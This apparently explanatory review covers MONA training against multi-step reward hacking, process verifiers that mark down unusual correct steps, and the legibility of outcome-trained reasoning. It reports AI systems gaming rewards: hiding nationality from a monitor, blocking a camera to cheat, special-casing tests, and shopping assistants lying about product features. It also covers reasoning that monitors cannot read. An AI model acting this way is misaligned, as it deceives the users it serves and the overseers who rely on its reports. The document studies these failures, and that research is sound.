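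That model was better at lending, judged by its score. If its extra accuracy had come from a legitimate pattern that no loan officer knew about, MONA would probably have lost that accuracy too. The evaluator would have seen no reason to reward a summary for preserving the pattern, and training would not have rewarded the summary for the better decisions it led to.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the AI gained points for mentioning nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention it openly and still passed it on in disguise. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. Because the disguise appeared in this task even without the monitor's penalty, the comparison with antibiotics doesn't fully explain it.

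### Boxes and a camera

The third task was Camera Dropbox, the box-pushing game. The camera ends the game when it detects a box going into the hole, so an agent can block the camera's view with one of the two boxes, then push both in and earn a point for each.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that, in the data released with the original paper, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent cheating in 91.5 per cent of games and doing as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect forecasts, it never cheated. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent from a policy that always cheated, and it stopped cheating after MONA training. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour is rewarded, rather than just preventing the agent from discovering the trick.

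The perfect forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, and random noise was added to them to imitate a worse evaluator. Agents with poor forecasts or none had to look further ahead to learn the task. But an agent with no forecasts avoided cheating better than one with very noisy forecasts, so a misleading evaluator can be worse for safety than having none.

The researchers then made the trick harder by using translucent boxes, so that the agent needed as many as three to block the camera. The agent could now look further ahead without learning to cheat. Developers could use this result if they knew how many steps the shortest serious hack would take, but they usually won't know that.

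None of the three tasks contained a move 37, a good strategy that baffles the evaluator. The experiments show that MONA can avoid hacks, but they don't measure how much it would lose by missing such strategies.

The experiments provide some evidence that a system can improve on its evaluator. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether the evaluating model could simply choose the steps itself. One of the researchers replied that the AI's true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so it was learning to do better than an untrained copy of itself. The evidence from the loan task is stronger, because in the coding task the researchers had told the AI, but not its evaluator, to perform badly.

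### Six ways to build approval

How much safety and performance developers get depends on how the evaluator decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe. At the glue company they would work like this:

1. The supervisor predicts how well they would do if they finished the job themselves. The laboratory is worth 3 and the subsidiary 1, so the AI learns to choose neither.
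2. The supervisor predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. A supervisor who sees what the AI could do with a laboratory can now approve it. The researchers used this method in their main experiments.
3. The supervisor consults a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might see the value of the laboratory when the supervisor doesn't. But they might also foresee the fake sales and bet on high reported profits without telling anyone why.
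4. The supervisor finishes the job in a realistic simulator, or in the real world, and bases approval on the result. The laboratory still scores 3, because the supervisor would rent it out. The subsidiary scores badly too, unless the AI can nudge the supervisor into reporting fake sales without realising it.
5. The AI finishes the job in the simulator. The laboratory now scores 10, but the subsidiary scores 12 if the simulator includes whatever makes the fraud possible.
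6. The AI finishes the job in the real world, and the supervisor works out the approval from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The more approval depends on results, the higher the measured reward will generally be. But the list is ordered by safety, so performance needn't rise at every point. A supervisor who knew some chemistry might approve the laboratory after thinking about what the AI could do with it, but reject it after playing out their own plan in a simulator. A supervisor who let the AI play on in a simulator could have approved move 37, but the same method could lead them to approve fraud in a business.

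The researchers also tested approval that depends on simulated results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision using the AI's summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The AI had no incentive to increase its own later rewards, but the hack still returned, because the AI learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to take nationality into account.

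This counts against scoring steps by sampling continuations, because those scores can reward the first step of a hack as readily as a brilliant step that nobody would have endorsed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule them out as a source of approval.

### When the evaluator needs hindsight

Other researchers think evaluators should see more of the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see which products had the feature a customer wanted, such as 8K resolution in a television. The customers, played by a larger language model, had to rely on what the assistant told them. In one version of the training, customers rated the assistant right after the conversation. Ratings rose, but the customers' real benefit fell until they were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. One assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution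 when neither did.

In another version, the customer saw a simulated result of the purchase before giving a rating. Ratings and real benefit then rose together. Liang and colleagues also tested the assistants with people, who were more satisfied and made better choices when they used the assistants trained on these hindsight ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that a false answer is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They prefer to address it by helping evaluators judge answers better instead of using hindsight, which can bring back hacks that take several steps.

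The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the simulated result was a good measure of what customers wanted, and the assistant was fooling them. In the loan task, the measured result was wrong because it rewarded using nationality. Hindsight should help most where the measured result is more trustworthy than the evaluator's first impression, and foresight where it is less trustworthy. For many long tasks, developers may not know which to trust more.

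### What one step can do

Single-step hacks also appeared in the coding task. The AI sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This didn't require planning ahead. The penalty for long programs kept the trick from increasing the AI's reward, but a developer who hadn't thought of such a penalty might have rewarded it.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to spot and more likely to be useless than dangerous, but that depends on the size of the step. They advise developers to choose the largest step an evaluator can judge accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. Approving a program one line at a time might meet both conditions, while approving a finished program that runs a power station might meet neither. For a very capable AI, safe steps might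 have to be so small that they severely limit what it can do.

MONA doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, either. Each step toward a hack might happen to look best to the evaluator. An AI might also have goals that differ from its reward, and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. The training gives it no incentive to do so, but other parts of its development might have given it such goals.

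In 2025, the researchers advised developers to rely on better monitoring rather than MONA, because they thought the harm from reward hacking was still limited and usually fixable. They made an exception for developers who can't accept even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Later work

One of the researchers wrote in the online discussion that the core team had moved on to other projects. The team had also tested a fourth task, in which two AIs bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the AIs to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The AIs tried taking turns but never settled on it under either method, so the test was inconclusive.

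*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a partial replication. It reproduced the part of the box experiment that calculates the agent's best policy directly, but it took the figures for trained agents from the released data and didn't repeat the coding or loan tasks. Its pilot runs with learned evaluators lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The paper notes that the lack of cheating in these runs may mean little, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

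In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether giving more precise credit to individual steps prevents hacking. They trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid-based games. In one game, a short route crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses points for using it only when a supervisor is present. Training taught the models to take the short route. An algorithm that compared different actions taken from the same position made no difference, because the models had settled on the shortcut before discovering the safe route. The study didn't test MONA, and later rewards were still credited to earlier steps, so its warning applies to step-level credit in general rather than to step-only training.

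In another game, a boat race, the agent earned points for crossing marked squares. The larger models learned to move back and forth over one square instead of completing laps. They scored about 22 on the measured reward and close to zero on the designers' real goal, compared with about 50 for an agent that completed laps. Crossing the square earns points immediately, so an agent trained to ignore later rewards might still learn to do this. An evaluator would also have to mark the move down, which should be easy here because anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't making progress.

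## Do step verifiers mark down correct but unusual steps?

No person can check the millions of steps in a large training run, so developers who train on step scores usually leave the scoring to a step verifier, whose errors then carry over into the scores. If verifiers regularly reject correct steps because they look unusual, training on their scores will limit what the model can do, even where people would have approved the steps.

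### Where the labels come from

A verifier learns from solutions in which each step is labelled right or wrong. People can do the labelling, as they did for PRM800K, a public data set from Lightman and colleagues. A language model can also read the problem and the solution and judge each step.

Where the answers are known, many developers score a step by having a model, called the completer, finish the solution from that step several times. These sampled continuations are called rollouts. Using them spares people the labelling but takes a lot of computing, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out. If five of eight rollouts reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.625, known as a soft label. A hard label marks the step as either right or wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated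 Process Supervision* (2024) counts a partial solution as correct if any of its rollouts reaches the right answer. To find the first error with less computing, it starts in the middle of a wrong solution. If a rollout from there succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, it must have come already. Repeating this on the half that contains the error soon locates the wrong step.

Some verifiers need no labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert plus and minus signs after the steps of a solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to each arrangement. They then train a verifier to find the most probable arrangements.

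### One success in eight tries

A rollout label is a forecast of what the completer would achieve if it took over. The glue company's supervisor made the same kind of forecast. They valued the laboratory at 3 because they would only have rented it out.

Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions. The usual one starts by giving each point coordinates, and the completer reaches the right answer from there seven times in eight. The other starts by reflecting the triangle in one of its sides. This leads to a much shorter proof, but the trick is rare in the completer's training data, and the completer succeeds only once in eight tries. The two steps are equally correct, but the coordinate step scores 0.875 and the reflection scores 0.125. A mistake can score higher than the reflection if the completer usually corrects it. An arithmetic slip, for example, might still lead to the right answer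 six times in eight and score 0.75.

Hard labels are more favourable to the reflection, since one success is enough to mark it correct, but they still depend on luck. If the completer's chance of success is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail about 34 per cent of the time, and the reflection will be labelled "wrong". If the chance is one in fifty, this happens 85 per cent of the time.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how many of the eight attempts should have to succeed for a step to count as correct. Their verifiers got worse as they raised the threshold, and they recommend treating a step as wrong only if every attempt fails. We would expect this result if low scores often belong to steps that are sound but hard to continue from.

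Unfamiliarity is only one reason for a low score. *TIM-PRM* (2025) points out that an ordinary first step can score badly on a hard problem because the completer rarely solves the problem from any starting point. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the score reflects what comes after a step rather than whether the step is correct.

The score also depends on which model completes the solution. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used rollouts from two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, to label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. So a completer that could use reflections would have given the geometry step a high score. The penalty comes from the completer's limits, and developers can reduce it by using a better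 completer.

### Correct solutions that fail the check

*ProcessBench* (2024) is a standard test of whether verifiers can find mistakes. It contains language models' solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad math. People marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and a verifier has to do the same.

Zhang and colleagues used it to compare labels from different sources. The second and third verifiers in the table were trained on the same 860,000 solutions with different labels. The first was trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public collection of rollout labels, and the last on PRM800K.

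| Source of the labels | Correct school solutions passed | Correct olympiad solutions passed | Olympiad errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Rollouts (the team's own) | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| A judging model | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

The verifier trained on the team's own rollouts rejected more than half of the correct olympiad solutions. Another of the team's rollout-trained verifiers passed only 28 per cent of them. A solution passes only if all its steps do, so the verifiers reject a smaller share of correct steps than of correct solutions. If a typical solution has ten steps, a pass rate of 28 per cent could mean that the verifier rejects about 12 per cent of correct steps.

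The first row complicates what looks like good evidence that rollouts punish unfamiliar steps. The verifier there was also trained on rollout labels, but it passed 94 per cent of the correct olympiad solutions and missed nearly all the errors. Rollout labels can therefore produce a verifier that is much too strict or one that accepts almost anything, so something besides the labelling method must explain the difference.

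The results for the verifier trained on human labels are more encouraging. It was only slightly more likely to reject correct solutions when the problems were harder and less familiar. Its labels covered only the MATH data set, where it passed 90 per cent of correct solutions, compared with 87 per cent on the harder olympiad problems.

Rejecting good solutions also did little harm when the verifiers only had to choose among finished solutions. A verifier that scores everything too low can still rank the best solution first. Zhang and colleagues had each verifier pick the best of eight attempts at every olympiad problem. The strict rollout-trained verifier picked a correct answer 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 44.0 per cent for the one trained on human labels.

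The team trained its final verifiers only on solutions for which rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. The smaller of these verifiers passed 85.5 per cent of correct olympiad solutions and located 55.7 per cent of errors. The filter would discard the solution with the reflected triangle if the judge found the reflection sound but the completer could not reach the correct answer from it. A verifier trained on the remaining solutions would have fewer chances to learn that reflections can be right, though it would not learn that they are wrong.

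A verifier can catch most errors and still accept nearly all correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, which the researchers simply asked to judge the solutions, passed 95.6 per cent of the correct olympiad solutions and located 80.2 per cent of the errors.

### Solutions that go wrong and recover

Models that reason at length often try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Many verifiers were trained on data labeled only up to the first error, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. This common kind of reasoning, called backtracking, therefore differs from the verifiers' training data.

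Yang and colleagues tested three public verifiers on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was correct in the first set, while each solution in the second contained a mistake that was later corrected.

| Verifier | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

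All three did worse on the self-corrected solutions, but these solutions contain a wrong step, so a verifier that objects to it may be right. Researchers disagree about how to count such cases. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, looked at the 15.3 per cent of *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. They wanted to know whether the answer was right, so they counted rejecting one of these solutions as a failure. Zhang and colleagues used the same category of solutions to test whether verifiers could find the wrong step, so they counted passing one as a failure.

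Scores for individual steps avoid this ambiguity. Yang and colleagues also collected 800 solutions and labelled each step with the help of OpenAI's o1 model and human checkers. They counted a step as correct if it fixed an earlier mistake or started again without error. The public Math-Shepherd verifier rejected 62 per cent of the correct steps, and Skywork's rejected 65 per cent. A verifier trained on human labels rejected only about 4 per cent, and one that the team trained on the Math-Shepherd data rejected less than 1 per cent, but both accepted many wrong steps.

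The researchers then had a judging model label solutions by their rule about corrections, and trained a new verifier on those labels. It rejected 19 per cent of correct steps, but 85 per cent of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with about 63 per cent for the most lenient verifiers. So better labels can teach a verifier to recognise at least some of the good steps that come after an error.

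Step verifiers can wrongly reject long solutions even when nothing in them is unusual. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, at random, and passes a solution only if it accepts every step. It will pass 82 per cent of correct ten-step solutions but only 36 per cent of those with 50 steps. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of a step verifier's overall score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. In their tests across 14 subjects, including law and history, verifiers that judged whole solutions handled long reasoning better. If unusual solutions also tend to be long, a step verifier may reject them for their length alone.

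### Another model's way of writing

A verifier might also mark down good steps because a model with a different style wrote them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, using 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems written by three of the leading models of 2025. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking the solutions' 1,860 steps.

The models then checked one another's work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 per cent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1 per cent of those in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5. It was therefore about twice as likely to reject a correct step from GPT-5 as one of its own, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct.

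This result is close to the ceiling objection, in which a weaker evaluator marks down good work by a stronger system. But the result doesn't show why Gemini rejected those steps. GPT-5's solutions may have been unconventional, or they may have been shorter or solved harder problems. When GPT-5 was the verifier, the share of correct steps it accepted varied less across the models that wrote them.

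Yang and colleagues also took verifiers trained on solutions by a Qwen-based model and used them to pick the best of 64 solutions by a Llama-based one. The verifier trained on rollouts chose a correct answer 76 per cent of the time for the Qwen model and 44 per cent for the Llama model. For the verifier trained on the judge's labels, the figures were 79 and 52 per cent. Most of the gap may be because the Llama model was worse at mathematics, but the smaller gap with the judge's labels suggests that rollouts make a verifier depend more on one model's habits.

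### The opposite mistake

Recent studies focus much more on verifiers that are too generous than on ones that are too strict. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on PRMBench, a test made by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
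| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |

Only the last of these rejects good steps more often than it accepts bad ones. The others have a high false-positive rate (the share of wrong steps that a verifier accepts). Agrawal and colleagues partly attribute this to the training data. In PRM800K, 73 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14 per cent of the complete solutions are, because one bad step makes a whole solution incorrect. A verifier trained on this data does fairly well by accepting most steps.

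Pandit and colleagues found the same bias on olympiad problems. Weaker verifiers accepted almost every step, right or wrong. Judging from its average scores, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and caught about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. One Gemini solution treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point. The human checkers caught the mistake, but a fairly strong open model accepted the step.

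A verifier like this rejects very little, so it could hardly limit a system by rejecting unusual steps. But it can't distinguish a brilliant step from a plausible mistake. That can still hold the system back, because the upper bound on the loss from a bad forecast includes overrating the chosen step as well as underrating the best one.

Agrawal and colleagues go further and argue that false positives do more harm. Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those but also accepts a fraction α of the wrong ones. If developers pick any accepted solution from a very large number, the chance that it is correct is

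p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If a fifth of the solutions are correct and the verifier accepts all of those and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, 26 per cent of the solutions it accepts are correct, and generating more won't raise that share. If it accepts only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the share rises to 71 per cent. Rejecting correct solutions only makes the search slower. If a verifier rejects nine in ten correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, only 2 per cent of solutions pass, but all of them are correct, and a batch of 100 will contain at least one that passes about 87 per cent of the time.

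The proof assumes that the verifier accepts at least some correct solutions, which may be false for a particular problem. If the only way to solve a problem is to reflect the triangle, and the verifier rejects every reflection, more attempts won't help. A few problems like this could exist even if the average false negative rate is tiny, and they are the ones that matter to the ceiling objection.

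Training verifiers to accept fewer wrong steps can also make them mark down steps that skip ahead. Agrawal and colleagues train their verifier on pairs of steps, one better than the other. They create extra pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and labelling it the worse next step. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the final root before doing the simplification. The root may be correct, but the verifier learns to mark it down because it comes too early. The method reduced false positives on PRMBench from 69 to 47 per cent, but it might also teach a verifier to mark down correct steps from a system that can work several steps ahead.

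Some designers explicitly tell the verifier to be strict. *PRISM* (2026) instructs its judging model to score any step with something missing, ambiguous or impossible to verify the same as a wrong one. This is a sensible precaution against plausible nonsense, but it also means that a correct step the judge can't follow will get −1.

### What rejection does in training

Training a model on a verifier's scores makes it less likely to write the solutions the verifier rejected again. If the verifier wrongly rejects correct solutions, training could remove a way of reasoning altogether, whereas the same errors only slow the search when the verifier is used to pick among finished solutions.

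Some evidence suggests that step scores make models more cautious. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes models that learned to give conservative analyses and short answers, which left the verifier less to criticise but also left out the kind of step that could have solved the problem. The models often described a problem's conditions thoroughly and then chose a wrong approach to solving it.

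*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses a reward designed not to discourage exploration. When a solution fails, the reward penalises only the lines of thought directly responsible for the wrong answer. It doesn't penalise ideas the model tried and dropped, since they might have worked if the model had pursued them. This helps only if the system knows the final result and can tell which ideas caused the failure.

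Generous verifiers also cause problems in training. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a verifier trained on correct labels was prone to rapid reward hacking when they used it as the reward. Their own verifier, trained without labels, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters became 4 per cent more accurate when trained with this verifier than when rewarded for correct final answers. So training on step scores can work better than training on final answers, at least for a model this small and problems that people know how to solve.

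### Unfamiliar to the verifier, or to everyone

A verifier can reject a good step because it was trained on too few like it. A person with the relevant knowledge might approve the same step immediately. For example, any geometry teacher could explain the reflected triangle, even if the completer couldn't use it. Better labels, more varied solutions or a stronger judge should help with steps like this.

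The ceiling objection, in contrast, is about steps whose value no available evaluator can recognise in advance. None of the benchmarks can show how often such steps occur, because people decided which steps were correct, so every false negative is a step that a person endorsed and a verifier rejected.

The rules can even hide the steps that matter most to the objection. The mathematicians who worked for Pandit and colleagues marked a step as wrong unless the solution justified it properly. If a model had made a correct leap that they couldn't follow, they would have recorded an error, and a verifier that rejected the leap would have been scored as correct.

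None of these studies separates conventional correct steps from unconventional ones, and such tests seem to be rare. A direct test could use problems with two valid solutions of similar length and difficulty, one standard and one seldom taught. If a verifier consistently scored the seldom-taught solution lower, unfamiliarity would be the likely reason. Mathematicians could then assess both solutions, without being told which was which, to show whether people also have trouble recognising the lower-scored steps as correct.

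If a developer uses a verifier as the evaluator, a system trained on its scores will still lose the reflection, whether or not a geometry teacher would have liked it. But that loss is much stronger evidence about the verifier and its training data than about the limits of what people can endorse.

### When the experts had the wrong answer

Human graders can also reject work that is better than their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists in different fields. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved 49 of them when it could search the web and run programs.

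At first, the researchers thought Astra had got several other problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

The researchers had graded only final numerical answers, so this isn't evidence about how experts judge steps. If anything, it shows that outcome supervision can have the same fault, because training on the original answers would have penalised Astra for being right.

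The experts could also recognize the correct answers, since they accepted them once they had checked their own work. But they checked only because of the disagreement. Checking this way is practical for 50 problems, but not for every disagreement in a large training run.

AI graders also make such mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics research projects, lists "false grading" among the reasons GPT-6 Astra lost marks. In these cases, the agent's work and the marking scheme were both correct, but the AI reviewer marked the work down, often because the reviewer had not followed its instructions. The work did not have to be unusual for this to happen. Training with the same reviewer and no checks would have taught the agent to avoid something it had done correctly.

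## What systems trained on results have achieved, and whether people can follow it

Silver and Sutton predicted that AI would have to learn from results to go beyond what human experts can appreciate. If they are right, much of the success of systems trained on results should come from steps that no evaluator would have approved in advance. Reasoning models and the mathematics of 2026 provide a way to test this.

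### Reasoning without human examples

The clearest early case is R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature*, Guo and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores, and that a model left to itself may find better ones. This is close to the ceiling objection. They therefore skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came only from fixed rules, and nobody judged the reasoning. A program checked whether the final answer was right or the code worked, and whether the response followed the required format.

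The model's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

R1-Zero mostly learned familiar habits. It began to check its own work, go back over doubtful lines and try a second method when the first one failed. Teachers try to instil the same habits in pupils, and an evaluator who saw the model recheck a sum would probably have approved. Training on results may still have taught it things an evaluator could not, such as when a second check is worth the extra time. But the habits themselves were easy to recognise as useful, unlike move 37. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can do without human examples, which concerns the limit on imitation, but much weaker evidence that people could not have recognised what it was doing well.

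DeepSeek's team (Guo and colleagues) also tried process reward models and gave them up for three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model invites reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining it. The team still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers. Their objections concern reliability and the resources required, and they did not report that a reward model had rejected brilliant reasoning.

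### What readable reasoning costs

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they also rewarded it based on the share of its words in the right language.

They measured the effect of that reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse at coding. The full-sized R1 scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME after the early stage built on readable examples, but further training raised its score to 79.8 per cent, a little above R1-Zero's. R1 had more training of several kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate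 the effect of readability, but it does show that a model can become much easier to read without ending up worse at competition mathematics.

Keeping to one language is a small part of what step-only training would require. A bilingual reader could follow much of the mixed text anyway, and people can understand a step without being able to endorse it. Anyone can read "king to e6" in the 262-move chess ending, but an unaided expert would see no reason to reward it. R1 also still learned mainly from results, with the language reward added. The performance lost by making its reasoning legible is therefore probably less than what would be lost by restricting a model to endorsable steps.

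In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a strong model to solve grade-school word problems. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The team then trained the strong model against a much smaller verifier. The strong model earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct when playing a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that it rated as correct when playing a sneaky one. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. As training went on, people got better at checking the helpful solutions, even though the training used no human judgements of them. But the helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely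 for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

Every problem in that data set has a solution that a twelve-year-old could follow, so the model can't have needed obscure steps to reach the right answers. Losing half the gain therefore doesn't support the third premise. The loss must have come from the training method, perhaps because a weak verifier gives a noisier reward than an answer key. A better method could reduce it, which would be impossible for a loss caused by the best solutions being beyond people's understanding.

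*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 newer reasoning models. Most drifted into text that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, especially on harder questions, and then gave a clear final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception.

Jose tested in two ways whether the unreadable parts help. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the model was evidently using the rest. But when he had models answer the same question many times, the more readable attempts were no less accurate than the others.

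These results are consistent with each other if the strange passages contain real working that the model could also have written plainly. Deleting that working would then spoil the answer, but writing it legibly would not. The evidence suggests that outcome training leaves models free to write illegibly and that they often do, but it doesn't show that they gain much from it. Competition problems are a limited test, though, because each has a short solution that someone already knows.

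### A proof in 17 million lines

Nobody knew a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Mathematicians have a smooth formula, Li(x), that estimates it well, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards. In words, the primes never stray far from their expected distribution. The problem had been open for more than 160 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' move 37.

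The number theory proof is a better test case than AlphaGo's move because number theorists had no other proof, whereas AlphaGo had other moves that were about equally good.

Alpöge published no paper with it. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2k and 2m, adds them to get 2(k + m), and points to the definition of "even". A small program called the kernel accepts each inference only if it follows from the definitions and from what came before. This check doesn't depend on the argument's overall plan or the author's ability.

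People still have some work to do when Lean checks a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes four questions posted by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a subtly altered one, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

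The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, answered all four within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed the code proved exactly this statement. Several proof checkers written by different programmers accepted the result, and two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under half an hour. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it.

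So mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true well before they had any idea why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Whether experts would have approved

The proof is simple in outline. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it rests on one hard estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes, and two well-understood ways of transforming it. Standard analysis turns the bound into the statement that a particular function has no zeros in half of the plane, and a known symmetry then gives the hypothesis. A number theorist could have approved this plan in advance, in the sense of agreeing that the estimate would be enough to prove the hypothesis.

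The trouble is that the proof reaches the estimate through long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Mathematicians often use one such lift, or a few. But Claude suggested a chain whose length grows like √x for a sum over primes up to x, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a short description of the argument made no sense to experts in the field. One wrote that it read as if "written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

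This is close to a direct observation of what the ceiling objection predicts, because competent evaluators looked at the idea behind a correct proof and would have dismissed it without the proof that it worked. It is the strongest evidence for the third premise, but it has one large weakness. The experts were judging a hurried four-page note, and Alpöge had warned that parts of it might make no sense because he was paraphrasing Claude's summaries of mathematics he hadn't mastered. A careful explanation might have been received better, especially if the specialists could ask questions.

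Alpöge acted as an evaluator, working with Claude for weeks and deciding which suggestions to pursue. He had already chosen the general approach, by analogy with a simpler setting. By his own account, Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he continued without fully understanding what it was doing. He could do so safely because Lean would catch any mistake. A supervisor who had to understand each step before allowing the next would probably have stopped at that point, or spent months learning the theory first.

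### Correct lines and useful lines

Lean accepts this proof step by step, but that doesn't show that step-only training could have produced it. Lean checks whether a step is correct, while an overseer giving foresight approval has to forecast how useful it will be. All of AlphaGo's moves were legal too, and checking a line of a proof is much like checking that a move is legal, because a valid line can't make the proof wrong but may do nothing to advance it.

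The proof's history shows that a proof can be correct and still contain much that it doesn't need. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version five days after the first. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. The first version, all of which Lean had accepted, was about 220 times as long as the compact one, though denser code accounts for some of the difference. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as betting, before the rewrite, that most of the first version would turn out to be unnecessary.

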